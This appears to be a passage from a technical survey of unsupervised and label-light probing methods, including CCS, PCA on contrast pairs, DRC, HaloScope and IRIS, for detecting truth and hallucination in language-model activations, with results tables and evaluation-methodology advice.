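Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topic, inference between sentences, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense. They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest) and wrote them out with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They compared their methods with each model's direct answers, after adjusting the threshold so that it gave each answer half the time. They also trained a probe on the correct answers to estimate how well a direction could do when found with labels.

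| Method (accuracy, %) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, adjusted | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CRC-TPC | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal salience search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
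| Labelled probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

Bimodal salience search also uses the difference vectors. It looks for a direction along which they form two tight clusters, by minimising the ratio of within-cluster variance to total variance. Stretching a direction changes both variances by the same factor, so this method avoids the objection that variance depends on an arbitrary scale. In T0, it beat CRC-TPC by almost 14 points. The labelled probe reached 90.5% in T0, so the information was present, and PC1 probably reflected something with more variance.

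CRC-TPC's mean accuracy is 98% of CCS's. (An earlier version of the paper gave CRC-TPC 69.2%, which is 97%.) Guessing would score 50%, so it is fairer to compare gains over guessing, and CRC-TPC's gain is 95% of CCS's. Three quite different objectives gave nearly the same result, and all three use contrast pairs and subtract group averages. The accuracy probably comes mostly from the pairs, and the logical consistency loss, which gets most of the attention, probably adds little. Running the same PCA on unpaired answers to the same questions would test this directly.

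Burns and colleagues also put a list of absurd questions and answers in front of each prompt, to test whether the methods would stay accurate when the model's own answers got worse. With UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CRC-TPC fell from 78.8% to 76.7% and CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but it isn't clear that the list misled the model. Putting correct answers in the list had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may just have disrupted the model's output.

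CCS directions carried over between datasets. A direction that CCS found from Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than directions found separately on each one. Burns and colleagues still subtracted group averages separately for each dataset, so using a direction on a new task requires a batch of unlabelled pairs from that task.

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a replication of CCS, makes these accuracies look less impressive. It used UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where a probe trained on labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Random directions averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets, partly because each direction is scored with whichever sign gives higher accuracy, so none can score below 50%. One of the CCS researchers replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the error rate by a factor of five, and doubted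 that random directions do so well in most models.

The same replication ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all previous ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. In UnifiedQA, for example, it went from 92% to 91% when CCS could no longer use its original direction. But removing one direction, the difference between the average true and average false activations, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%.

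These findings are compatible. Twenty perpendicular directions can each lie at about 77° to the same truth direction, so that each picks up a small part of the signal, which is enough for high accuracy when there is little noise. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that CCS or PCA has found the direction in which the model represents truth, because the method may have found one of many directions that partly overlap with it.

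### What the confidence loss does

Burns and colleagues included the confidence loss to stop CCS from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested whether the loss has other effects. They trained each probe from 30 random starts on activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, using a symmetric version of the loss that also rewards probabilities close to 1.

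On five datasets where CCS works well, they trained probes with only one of the two losses. Accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, close to that of full CCS, but between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. They then blocked the 0.5 solution without using the confidence loss, by fixing the length of θ at 1 and removing directions along which the data don't vary. The consistency loss still did poorly, with average accuracies between 58% and 77%, so the confidence loss must do more than rule out the 0.5 solution.

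Schouten and Bloem argue that the confidence loss pulls CCS towards directions of high variance. This loss is small only if θᵀφ̃(x) is far from zero for most texts. If the length of θ is fixed, training can achieve this by pointing θ where the activations are spread out, as PCA does. On IMDB film reviews, directions trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the activations' first principal component. A random direction in Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016. Directions trained with only the consistency loss had almost no overlap with the leading components.

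The consistency loss performs poorly on its own because it is easily satisfied by a direction along which the activations don't vary. Every text then has a score near zero and a probability near 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair add up to about 1 whatever the texts say. Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should count only in proportion to the variance along a direction.

### Looking for variance that grows in the differences

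For any direction v, let a be the score of a "Yes" activation and b the score of the matching "No" activation. Schouten and Bloem use a standard identity to break up what CRC-TPC maximises:

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b).

The two variances measure how spread out the scores are, which is roughly what the confidence loss rewards. The covariance is negative when the members of a pair tend to have opposite scores, which is roughly what the consistency loss rewards. PCA on difference vectors therefore combines both parts of CCS. It can also fail in the same way, because it can select a direction just because the scores along it are widely spread, even if the covariance isn't negative.

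Schouten and Bloem's alternative compares the variance in the differences with the variance that was already there. Let D be the matrix whose rows are the difference vectors, and let X contain all the individual "Yes" and "No" activations as rows, after subtracting the group averages. Their main version, difference-relative contrast (DRC), solves

(DᵀD − XᵀX)v = μv

and keeps the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue μ. The terms for Var(a) and Var(b) cancel, so apart from a constant factor, μ is just −2Cov(a, b). Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) divides where DRC subtracts, and solves DᵀDv = ωXᵀXv. Its eigenvalue ω is 2 if the paired scores are exact opposites, 1 if they are unrelated and have equal variance, and 0 if they are identical.

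The table below shows the difference with made-up numbers for three directions.

| Direction | Var(a) and Var(b) | Cov(a, b) | CRC-TPC: variance of differences | DRC: variance gained | RRC: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (paired scores are opposites) | 1 each | −1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise (paired scores are unrelated) | 5 each | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Topic (paired scores are identical) | 16 each | 16 | 0 | −32 | 0 |

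None of the three methods selects the topic direction. DRC and RRC select the truth direction, but CRC-TPC selects the noise direction because the differences within contrast pairs vary most along it.

DRC still favours large features over small ones if the pairs differ in both. RRC does not depend on how the directions are scaled, but it needs plenty of data. When there are fewer activations than dimensions, there are usually directions along which the paired scores are exact opposites by coincidence, and these also get the maximum ratio of 2.

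Schouten and Bloem had also hoped to distinguish two directions that researchers often treat as one. The best direction for classifying statements is perpendicular to the boundary between true and false, while the best direction for intervening is the one along which an activation has to move to change from true to false or back. The two coincide only if truth is unrelated to the other features that vary in the data. DRC and RRC each give a single direction for both uses, so a direction that classifies well under either method could still be the wrong one for intervening.

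### How token choice moves truth between components

Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on nine datasets, recording activations at the answer and at the full stop after it. The table gives accuracies as percentages. PC1 is the first principal component of the difference vectors, so its accuracy is the same as CRC-TPC's.

| Dataset | Answer: PC1 | Full stop: PC1 | Full stop: best of PC2–PC5 | Full stop: DRC | Full stop: CCS median |
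|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99 | 51 | 97 (PC2) | 99 | 98 |
| Number comparisons | 100 | 56 | 94 (PC4) | 93 | 92 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 53 | 92 (PC2) | 93 | 93 |
| Spanish–English translations | 98 | 99 | 61 (PC5) | 99 | 99 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 87 | 53 (PC5) | 89 | 88 |
| Ent_bank | 82 | 86 | 61 (PC3) | 89 | 93 |
| SNLI (inference) | 77 | 81 | 67 (PC2) | 87 | 85 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 54 | 49 | 65 (PC5) | 48 | 47 |
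| RTE (inference) | 49 | 58 | 66 (PC2) | 58 | 57 |

For the city statements, PC1 is almost perfect at the answer but no better than guessing at the full stop, one token later. PC2 scores 97% there, so the information is still present. The same happens with Amazon reviews, and for number comparisons it is PC4 that separates true from false. Schouten and Bloem think PC1 in these cases is a direction with high variance overall. DRC finds truth in all three cases without labels, whereas choosing PC2 or PC4 would require them.

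A researcher who looked only at PC1 at the full stop would conclude that Llama-2-7B has no prominent representation of whether a city is in a given country, but PC1 one token earlier, at the same layer and on the same statements, would support the opposite conclusion. A failure of PC1 is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent truth. The full stop worked well for Marks and Tegmark's PCA on single statements, but it can be the worse choice for PCA on pairs.

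CCS is also sensitive to the final tokens. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that in GPT-J, adding "That's right!" or a request to mark the question made CCS much less accurate at the last layer, while adding a full stop made no difference. Labelled probes were unaffected, and CCS was less affected eight layers earlier. A plausible explanation is that the last layer mostly contains information for predicting the next token, and after "That's right!" the next token hardly depends on whether the statement was true. The effect did not appear in UnifiedQA.

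DRC and RRC come within about two points of CCS where CCS gives the same accuracy from every random start. Where CCS's accuracy varies between starts, they are more predictable but not always more accurate. On SNLI at the answer token, CCS ranged from 49% to 90% over the 30 starts, with a median of 86%, while DRC scored 82% and RRC 73%. On ent_bank at the full stop, CCS ranged from 48% to 94%. Its median of 93% was above DRC's 89%, but someone without labels could not tell whether a given run was accurate.

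### What a flat set of eigenvalues warns of

An advantage of DRC is that it returns a full list of directions with their eigenvalues, which can be examined without labels. If the pairs differ in exactly one respect, one direction should have a much larger eigenvalue than the rest, as it does for the Amazon reviews. In COPA, the top two eigenvalues both stand out from the rest, and in SNLI the eigenvalues decline gradually.

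A flat list means that the members of each pair differ in several ways at once, or that no single difference is consistent across pairs. CCS was least reliable on the datasets with flatter lists, as expected, because its loss then has several comparably good solutions and the random start determines which one it reaches. A researcher who sees a flat list should check the pairs for problems before drawing conclusions about the model.

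A steep drop in the eigenvalues suggests that one difference dominates, but that difference may not be truth. In COPA, the top direction followed the sentiment of the answers. No fixed threshold separates a steep list of eigenvalues from a flat one, but matching each "Yes" activation with the "No" activation of a randomly chosen question and solving the problem again can give a reference point. Random matching destroys any real opposition within pairs, so eigenvalues no larger than the ones it produces are probably noise.

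### Linear artificial tomography

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) also applies PCA to differences between paired activations, but the researcher already knows which member of each pair is correct. LAT is a form of representation engineering, which looks for a chosen concept in a model's activations as a whole instead of studying individual neurons. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps.

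| Step | Labels |
|---|---|
| Write pairs of prompts, one with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer | Used |
| Record the last token's activation at every layer | Not used |
| Subtract within each pair, centre the differences and keep PC1 at each layer | Not used once the pairs exist |
| Choose the sign of PC1 so that correct answers score higher | Used |
| Choose the layer whose PC1 best separates correct from incorrect answers in held-out pairs | Used |
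| Score a new answer by projecting its activation onto PC1 | Not used |

LAT therefore needs labels, although the calculation in its middle step doesn't use them. Its results show whether a correctness direction can be found with labels, but they can't show that someone without labels would find it. As the worked example showed, the members of each pair must also be in random order, because centring would otherwise remove the effect of correctness.

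Since LAT needs labels, one could instead train a probe on them directly. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) compared the two approaches at detecting false content in text with Llama-3.1-8B. On question answering from the HaluEval benchmark, LAT was right 77.3% of the time and logistic regression 92.8%. When the same directions were applied to a more general set of texts, LAT scored 80.1% and logistic regression 71.0%. Linear regression, which also uses the labels directly, scored 78.6% on the general texts. LAT's advantage there was therefore mostly over logistic regression, and is weak evidence that PCA finds something more general than a probe trained on labels.

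### Code correctness

Ribeiro and colleagues used LAT to look for a direction that separates working code from faulty code. Code suits this question because tests can determine whether a program is correct. They studied versions of Mistral, Qwen, CodeLlama and OpenCoder with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from HumanEval, whose problems resemble interview questions, and BigCodeBench, whose problems are harder and closer to practical programming.

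One experiment used the models' activations to pick the correct program from four candidates, which were the benchmark's reference solution and three failed attempts by language models. With directions fitted on 46 pairs from BigCodeBench, LAT picked the correct program in 50% to 56% of tasks, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. Asking the models for their confidence gave at most 41%. On HumanEval, with directions fitted on 15 pairs, LAT scored between 41% and 61%.

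This success may also be due to where the candidate programs came from. In both the fitting pairs and the test, the correct program was always a reference solution and the incorrect ones always came from language models. A direction that distinguished reference solutions from typical model output would score well without representing correctness. The models' probabilities clearly differed between the two sources. On BigCodeBench, choosing the program with the highest model probability was right only 5% to 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models gave reference solutions much lower probabilities than failed attempts.

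In another experiment, each model wrote ten programs for every task and LAT ranked them. All the candidates came from the same model, so LAT could not use their origin to tell them apart. The table shows how often the chosen program passed the tests on BigCodeBench. For the synthetic pairs in the last column, a single language model wrote both a correct and an incorrect solution to each of 20 tasks, and each fit used five of these pairs.

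| Model | One of four: LAT | Own programs: random choice | Own programs: LAT, BigCodeBench pairs | Own programs: LAT, synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 51.1% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen | 54.4% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| CodeLlama | 50.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| OpenCoder | 56.3% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 8.4% |

The directions that did so well in the first column did worse than random choice in all four models once origin was no longer a clue. Directions from the synthetic pairs, where origin was never a clue, beat random choice in three of the four. Both results are expected if the alternative explanation is correct. However, the differences are small. With 367 tasks, Mistral's drop from 3.5% to 1.4% is about eight programs, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that only a few of their ranking comparisons were statistically significant.

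On HumanEval, the ranking results were better but uneven. In Qwen, LAT's first choice passed 85.1% of the time, against 64.5% for random choice and 80.2% for the most probable program. But Qwen also reached 85.1% with a single attempt at a more conservative sampling setting, so generating and ranking ten programs was no more accurate. In OpenCoder, the direction from HumanEval pairs scored 63.6%, well below random choice at 76.9%, while the direction from synthetic pairs scored 80.2%. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the models have an internal representation of code correctness, but leave open whether it reflects the program's logic or surface patterns that tend to accompany working code.

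## Scoring a model's own answers without labels

Contrast pairs require the researcher to write two opposing answers in advance. In ordinary use, a model produces thousands of free-form answers, one per question, with no record of which are wrong. There is no opposite answer to subtract, so the effects of topic, length and wording remain in the activations. In *HaloScope*, Du, Xiao and Li (2024) proposed using PCA to sort such answers. They call untruthful answers hallucinations, as is common in this literature.

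### How HaloScope works

1. Let the model answer N questions. For each one, record the activation fᵢ at the last token of the answer, with the question in front of it.
2. Subtract the average activation and compute the SVD, which gives principal components v₁, v₂, … and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ….
3. Score each answer on the top k components:

   ζᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ (fᵢᵀvⱼ)², summing over j = 1, …, k.

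4. Pick a threshold T. Answers scoring above T get the provisional label "wrong", and the rest get "right".
5. Train a small neural network to predict the provisional labels from the activations, and use its output to judge new answers.

The term in brackets is the answer's coordinate along component j. Squaring it removes the sign, so ζ measures only the answer's distance from the average. This avoids the sign ambiguity of PCA, but someone still has to decide whether the distant answers are wrong or right.

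The weights σⱼ heavily favour the leading components. The squared coordinate along component j averages σⱼ²/N over the answers, so after weighting, the component adds σⱼ³/N to the average sum. A component with twice the singular value of another therefore contributes eight times as much to that sum. Setting all the weights to 1 lowered the AUROC by 0.008 to 0.038 in the four cases Du and colleagues tried.

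### Why wrong answers might lie further out

Du and colleagues assume that wrong answers are anomalous and lie further from the centre, and they link this assumption to situations where most answers are right. A small example shows how much the method depends on that majority. It has twenty answers with two coordinates each. On the first coordinate, right and wrong answers are 5 apart. The second is +1 or −1 depending on topic, and both topics are equally common among right and wrong answers. With k = 2, the scores are as follows.

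| Wrong answers out of 20 | First coordinate after centring (right, wrong) | Score of a right answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1, +4 | 6.7 | 73.8 |
| 10 | −2.5, +2.5 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| 16 | −4, +1 | 73.8 | 6.7 |

With four wrong answers, any threshold between 6.7 and 73.8 gives every answer the correct provisional label. With ten, the score is useless, and with sixteen, the same thresholds make every label wrong, even though the model separates right and wrong answers just as clearly.

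More generally, if a fraction π of the answers are wrong and the groups are g apart, centring puts the right answers at −πg and the wrong ones at (1−π)g. The wrong answers are further from zero only if π is below one half. But the variance due to correctness shrinks as wrong answers become rare. At π = 0.05, a wrong answer's squared distance is 361 times a right answer's, but the variance is only about a fifth of its maximum, so the direction may not be among the top k components that HaloScope uses.

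Wrong answers could also lie further out because they vary more, since there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. In that case the score could work for any π, and wrong answers would appear at both ends of a component. Either way, the score is high for any answer that is unusual along the leading components. If four of the twenty answers were refusals or concerned a rare topic, and they formed a distant cluster, they would get high scores whether or not they were wrong.

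The classifier in the last step can correct some of the errors in the provisional labels. If the errors are scattered, a network fitted to many examples tends to average them out. Du and colleagues found that the classifier beat the raw score on all four of their datasets. But it can't correct consistent errors, so if the labels mark every refusal as wrong, it will learn to detect refusals.

### The original results and their use of labels

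Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on four question-answering datasets. The model answers TruthfulQA and TriviaQA questions from memory, while CoQA and TyDiQA-GP questions come with a passage. They counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer, as scored by the learned metric BLEURT, was above 0.5. The table gives AUROCs. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probability to the tokens of its own answer.

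| Model and method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat: HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat: CCS on generated answers | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat: perplexity | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.785 |
| OPT-6.7B: HaloScope | 0.732 | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.810 |
| OPT-6.7B: CCS on generated answers | 0.639 | 0.539 | 0.580 | 0.646 |
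| OPT-6.7B: perplexity | 0.591 | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.640 |

On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained on correctness labels for all the same LLaMA answers reached 0.810. HaloScope, a 2024 method described as needing no human annotation, scored only slightly lower.

But HaloScope did use labels. Du and colleagues chose the layer, k and T using a validation set of 100 labelled answers, and on TruthfulQA they had another 512 unlabelled ones. They didn't report how well a probe trained on the 100 labelled answers alone would do, so it is unclear how much the unlabelled answers added. For OPT, they also took activations from a different point inside the layer, which raised the TruthfulQA result from 0.690 to 0.732. They appear to have picked that point using the same test results they report.

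The TruthfulQA figures are also noisy, since only about 200 questions were left for testing. Going from 500 to 512 unlabelled answers raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.786, and a different random split gave 0.764. The marking rule matters even more for some rival methods. When Du and colleagues replaced BLEURT with a measure based on overlapping word sequences, HaloScope's AUROC fell to 0.742 and that of perplexity fell from 0.568 to 0.426, which is worse than chance.

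### Later comparisons

HaloScope did much worse in a later benchmark with a wider range of tasks. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with tasks including mathematics, code, summarisation and tool use. Two of HaloScope's three authors took part, so an implementation deliberately unfavourable to it seems unlikely. The tested version uses training labels to choose k and to decide whether high or low scores mean "wrong". It then tries 17 thresholds, trains a classifier on the provisional labels from each, and keeps the threshold whose classifier best matches the true labels.

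Even with this help, HaloScope averaged between 0.566 and 0.609 on question answering across four Llama and Qwen models. SAPLMA, a labelled probe, averaged between 0.740 and 0.810. Perplexity, which needs no training or access to activations, averaged between 0.666 and 0.760. Across all task types, HaloScope ranged from 0.509 to 0.699.

The benchmark may understate how well the original method performs. Li and colleagues used the last layer by default and averaged the activations over the answer's tokens, whereas Du and colleagues used the last token and found that layers 8 to 14 worked best in LLaMA-2-7B-chat. The benchmark version also replaces the neural network with logistic regression. This could hurt performance because the provisional label "wrong" covers answers far from the centre in either direction, and a linear classifier can't separate both ends of an axis from the middle.

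Two other studies ran HaloScope on TruthfulQA alongside labelled probes. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) used general-purpose models. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

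| Study | Model | HaloScope | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 0.786 | 0.810 |
| Park and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.706 | 0.782 |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.813 | 0.817 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.578 | 0.787 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.581 | 0.694 |

HaloScope scores close to the labelled probe in two of the five rows and far below it for the two reasoning models. The gap was even larger for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where HaloScope scored 0.557 and the labelled probe 0.866. The activations clearly contained information about correctness, but distance along the leading components didn't capture it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stylistic variation in the reasoning can dominate activation-based scores, and one would expect this to defeat a method that relies on variance.

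*PARALLAX* (2026) compares 22 detectors on twelve models and finds that every label-free method, including HaloScope, performs near chance on freshly generated answers. Two labelled probes reliably do better, with a mean AUROC of 0.879 on one of the test sets.

By contrast, *SpanUQ* (2026) reports an average of 0.820 for HaloScope. But it describes HaloScope as PCA followed by logistic regression, trained on about 17,000 responses, with no scoring or provisional labels in between. That appears to be an ordinary labelled probe, so the result provides little evidence of how well HaloScope works without labels.

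### Using a few labels to train

Park and colleagues argue that the activations of an unmodified model often don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for this kind of sorting. To fix this, they add a single vector, the truthfulness separator vector (TSV), to the activations at an intermediate layer after the model has finished its answer. They train it on a few labelled answers (32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for the other datasets) so that right and wrong answers form two tight clusters in the last layer.

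The method then gives each unlabelled answer a provisional label according to which cluster it is nearer. It keeps the proportion of wrong answers the same as in the labelled set, so there is no need to assume that most answers are right. It then adds the 128 most confident cases to the training set and retrains the vector.

On LLaMA-3.1-8B, TSV scored 0.842 on TruthfulQA, against 0.706 for HaloScope. Of the 128 provisional labels, 95.3% were correct on TruthfulQA and 89.1% on TriviaQA. The provisional labels helped only once the labelled examples had separated the activations. With the vector, they raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.809 to 0.842. Without it, the clusters scored 0.522 before the provisional labels were added and 0.520 after.

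Both methods used the same 100 validation questions from TruthfulQA, so HaloScope had 100 labelled answers and TSV had 132. This makes the comparison more even than 32 labels against none. The main difference is that TSV used 32 of its labels to train the vector, while HaloScope used all of its labels to choose settings.

### Measuring how widely several answers spread

Another way to judge an answer without labels is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. EigenScore does this with activations instead of words. In the version that Li and colleagues implemented, the model generates five answers at random, and each answer's activations are averaged into one vector. The method then computes a covariance matrix Σ with one row and column per answer, adds a small constant α = 0.001 to the diagonal, and averages the logarithms of the singular values:

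EigenScore = (1/r) Σᵢ log₁₀ sᵢ,

where s₁, …, sᵣ are the singular values of Σ + αI.

Suppose each of the five vectors has variance 1 across its coordinates. If they are identical, every entry of Σ is 1, so one singular value is about 5 and the other four are 0.001. The score is then (0.7 − 12)/5, or about −2.3. If the vectors are unrelated, Σ is the identity matrix, all the singular values are about 1, and the score is about 0. A higher score means the answers are more spread out, which the method treats as a sign of error.

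EigenScore measures uncertainty for one question at a time and requires several generations for each. Its matrix describes how five answers to the question relate to each other, and the eigenvectors are combinations of those answers. Although both methods use an SVD, EigenScore finds no direction that represents correctness, so it provides no axis for projecting a new answer or steering the model.

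When a model confidently repeats the same mistake, its answers cluster tightly and get a low uncertainty score even though they are wrong. This should make TruthfulQA especially hard, because its questions draw on common misconceptions. In the two models of about 7 billion parameters that Du and colleagues tested, EigenScore's results were 0.519 and 0.418 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.740 and 0.701 on TriviaQA. Park and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models. Repeated mistakes are a plausible explanation but not a secure one, because EigenScore's TruthfulQA result in LLaMA-2-7B-chat rose from 0.519 to 0.673 when Du and colleagues changed the rule for marking answers.

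Spread seems more useful when the model has to work out the answer. On MATH-500, a set of hard mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues report 0.814 for EigenScore on Qwen3-8B, against 0.670 for the labelled probe and 0.598 for HaloScope. The test set has only 125 problems, but EigenScore also scored highest on the other reasoning model they tested.

### Can a model's confidence replace the labels?

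Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* that unsupervised detectors often rely on signals unrelated to factual correctness. Their main example is MIND, which cuts off Wikipedia articles, lets a model continue them, and labels each continuation by whether its named entities match the original text. A true sentence about Marie Curie can therefore be labeled a hallucination just because the article mentioned something else next. The objection also applies to HaloScope, since distance from the average is not inherently connected to truth.

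Their alternative, IRIS, prompts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check a statement step by step and then give its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the statement is correct. IRIS uses this confidence as a provisional label and trains a small network to predict it from the activation at the last token of the model's check. The table shows accuracy on three collections of statements, many of them written by people or other models.

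| Method (accuracy, %) | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 56.1 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| CCS | 63.2 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| Asking the model, with step-by-step reasoning | 87.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| IRIS | 90.4 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| Same network trained on correctness labels | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

Some of these comparisons make IRIS look better than it is. Srey and colleagues counted every statement with an above-median EigenScore as false, which works poorly unless about half the statements are false. On one part of HaluEval2, IRIS and both labelled probes got exactly the same accuracy, 93.22%, as they would if all three classified every statement the same way. On True-False, simply asking the model whether each statement is true achieves most of IRIS's accuracy.

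Confidence is a better proxy for truth than matching names, but a model can have high confidence in a misconception. IRIS then labels the misconception true and trains the network to predict that label. When Srey and colleagues had the model write its own training statements, half true and half false, one of the statements it wrote as false was that Google's motto is "Don't be evil", which was the company's motto for many years.

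IRIS uses provisional labels based on the model's own confidence, and it is less accurate than the network trained on correctness labels. The gap is 0.9 points on True-False, where the model already knows most of the answers, but it grows to 6.2 points on HaluEval2 and 9.4 on HELM, where the model's judgement is much less reliable. Both methods use the same activations, so the gap must come from the provisional labels. IRIS can smooth out erratic confidence, and in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters it beat the stated confidence by 12 points. But it cannot distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers, so it is weakest on the questions where an independent check would be most useful.

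## Testing whether a component tracks correctness

A researcher who keeps 20 components from each of 32 layers has 640 to compare with the correctness labels, so the best match may be due to chance. To check, the researcher needs to test that component on labelled examples that were not used to choose it.

### Three sets of questions

The safest procedure divides the questions into three sets.

| Set | What the researcher does | What goes wrong without a separate set |
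|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Computes the averages and components, then leaves them fixed | Components partly follow quirks of the examples that later test them |
| Selection | Uses labels to choose the sign, layer and component | The final score includes the luck of the best candidate |
| Test | Computes one AUROC, with an interval | No unbiased estimate is possible |

The fitting set needs no labels, so it can be large. Ribeiro and colleagues used this design for code. In each round they fitted PC1 at every layer on 10% of the tasks, chose the layer on another 10%, and tested it on the remaining 80%. In OpenCoder on HumanEval, PC1 at the layer chosen this way identified the right program 44.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% at the layer that did best on the test tasks. Part of that gap is due to luck, because the second layer was selected for its test score. But the selection set had only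 15 pairs, so it probably also led to some poor choices of layer.

When labels are scarce, cross-validation can replace the separate selection set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, keeps the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, and reports bootstrap intervals on separate evaluation sets.

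By contrast, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports the highest CCS accuracy over all layers and both signs. On Alpaca, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, that accuracy is 53.0%. With 933 test examples, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so the best of several dozen layers could easily reach 53% by chance. This selection doesn't undermine the paper's main comparison, because CCS scored lower even with the selection in its favour.

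All answers to one question must go into the same set, either selection or test. Suppose a model answers a hard chemistry question ten times and is wrong every time. If five of those answers are in each set, a component that only tracks whether a question is about chemistry will look predictive of correctness in both.

Leakage can also lower a score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe to detect when a passage contradicts what a model has memorised. The examples came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. When Yen split the examples at random, accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far below chance, because the probe tended to give each test example the label of its near-copy. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%.

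The confidence interval for the test AUROC should use the same grouping. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws whole questions with replacement, recomputes the AUROC a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Drawing individual answers would treat ten answers to one question as ten independent pieces of evidence. Canavan and colleagues' malicious-code data contain 3,438 command sequences but only 157 tasks. No task appears in both the training and test sets, which leaves roughly 30 tasks for testing.

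Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, shows how much a probe's results can depend on whether the test questions are new. A probe trained with correctness labels in Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 1.000 on its training questions and 0.848 on held-out ones. Tran also examined wrong answers that models kept after a user asked again. On the training questions, the probe's score for these answers rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. On held-out questions, the rise persisted in two models but not in four others.

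### Choosing the sign

PCA does not determine the sign of each component, and reversing the sign changes an AUROC of 0.30 to 0.70. Burns et al. and Canavan et al. kept whichever sign scored better on the test set.

Choosing whichever sign gives the higher accuracy has almost no effect on the measured accuracy of a strong component, since the wrong sign would never score higher, but it makes pure noise look slightly informative when a component is weak. Burns and colleagues tested on 400 examples for most datasets. With that many examples, the better of the two signs gives an average accuracy of about 52% on noise.

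Choosing the sign separately for each dataset also hides reversals, which is a more serious problem. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) computed an axis from affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The axis had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which it ranked almost exactly backwards. Choosing the better sign for each dataset would have changed the second figure to 0.921 and hidden the failure to generalise.

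A few labelled examples are enough to set the sign of a strong component. With five independent pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, a majority vote gives the right sign 94% of the time if the component's AUROC is 0.8, but only 68% of the time if it is 0.6. The researcher should then keep that sign for every later dataset.

### How high noise can score

Let n₁ be the number of correct examples and n₂ the number of incorrect ones. The AUROC is the share of the n₁n₂ correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct example scores higher. If the component is unrelated to correctness, the correct example has a 1/2 chance of scoring higher in each pair, so the pair's outcome (1 if it does, 0 if not) has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4.

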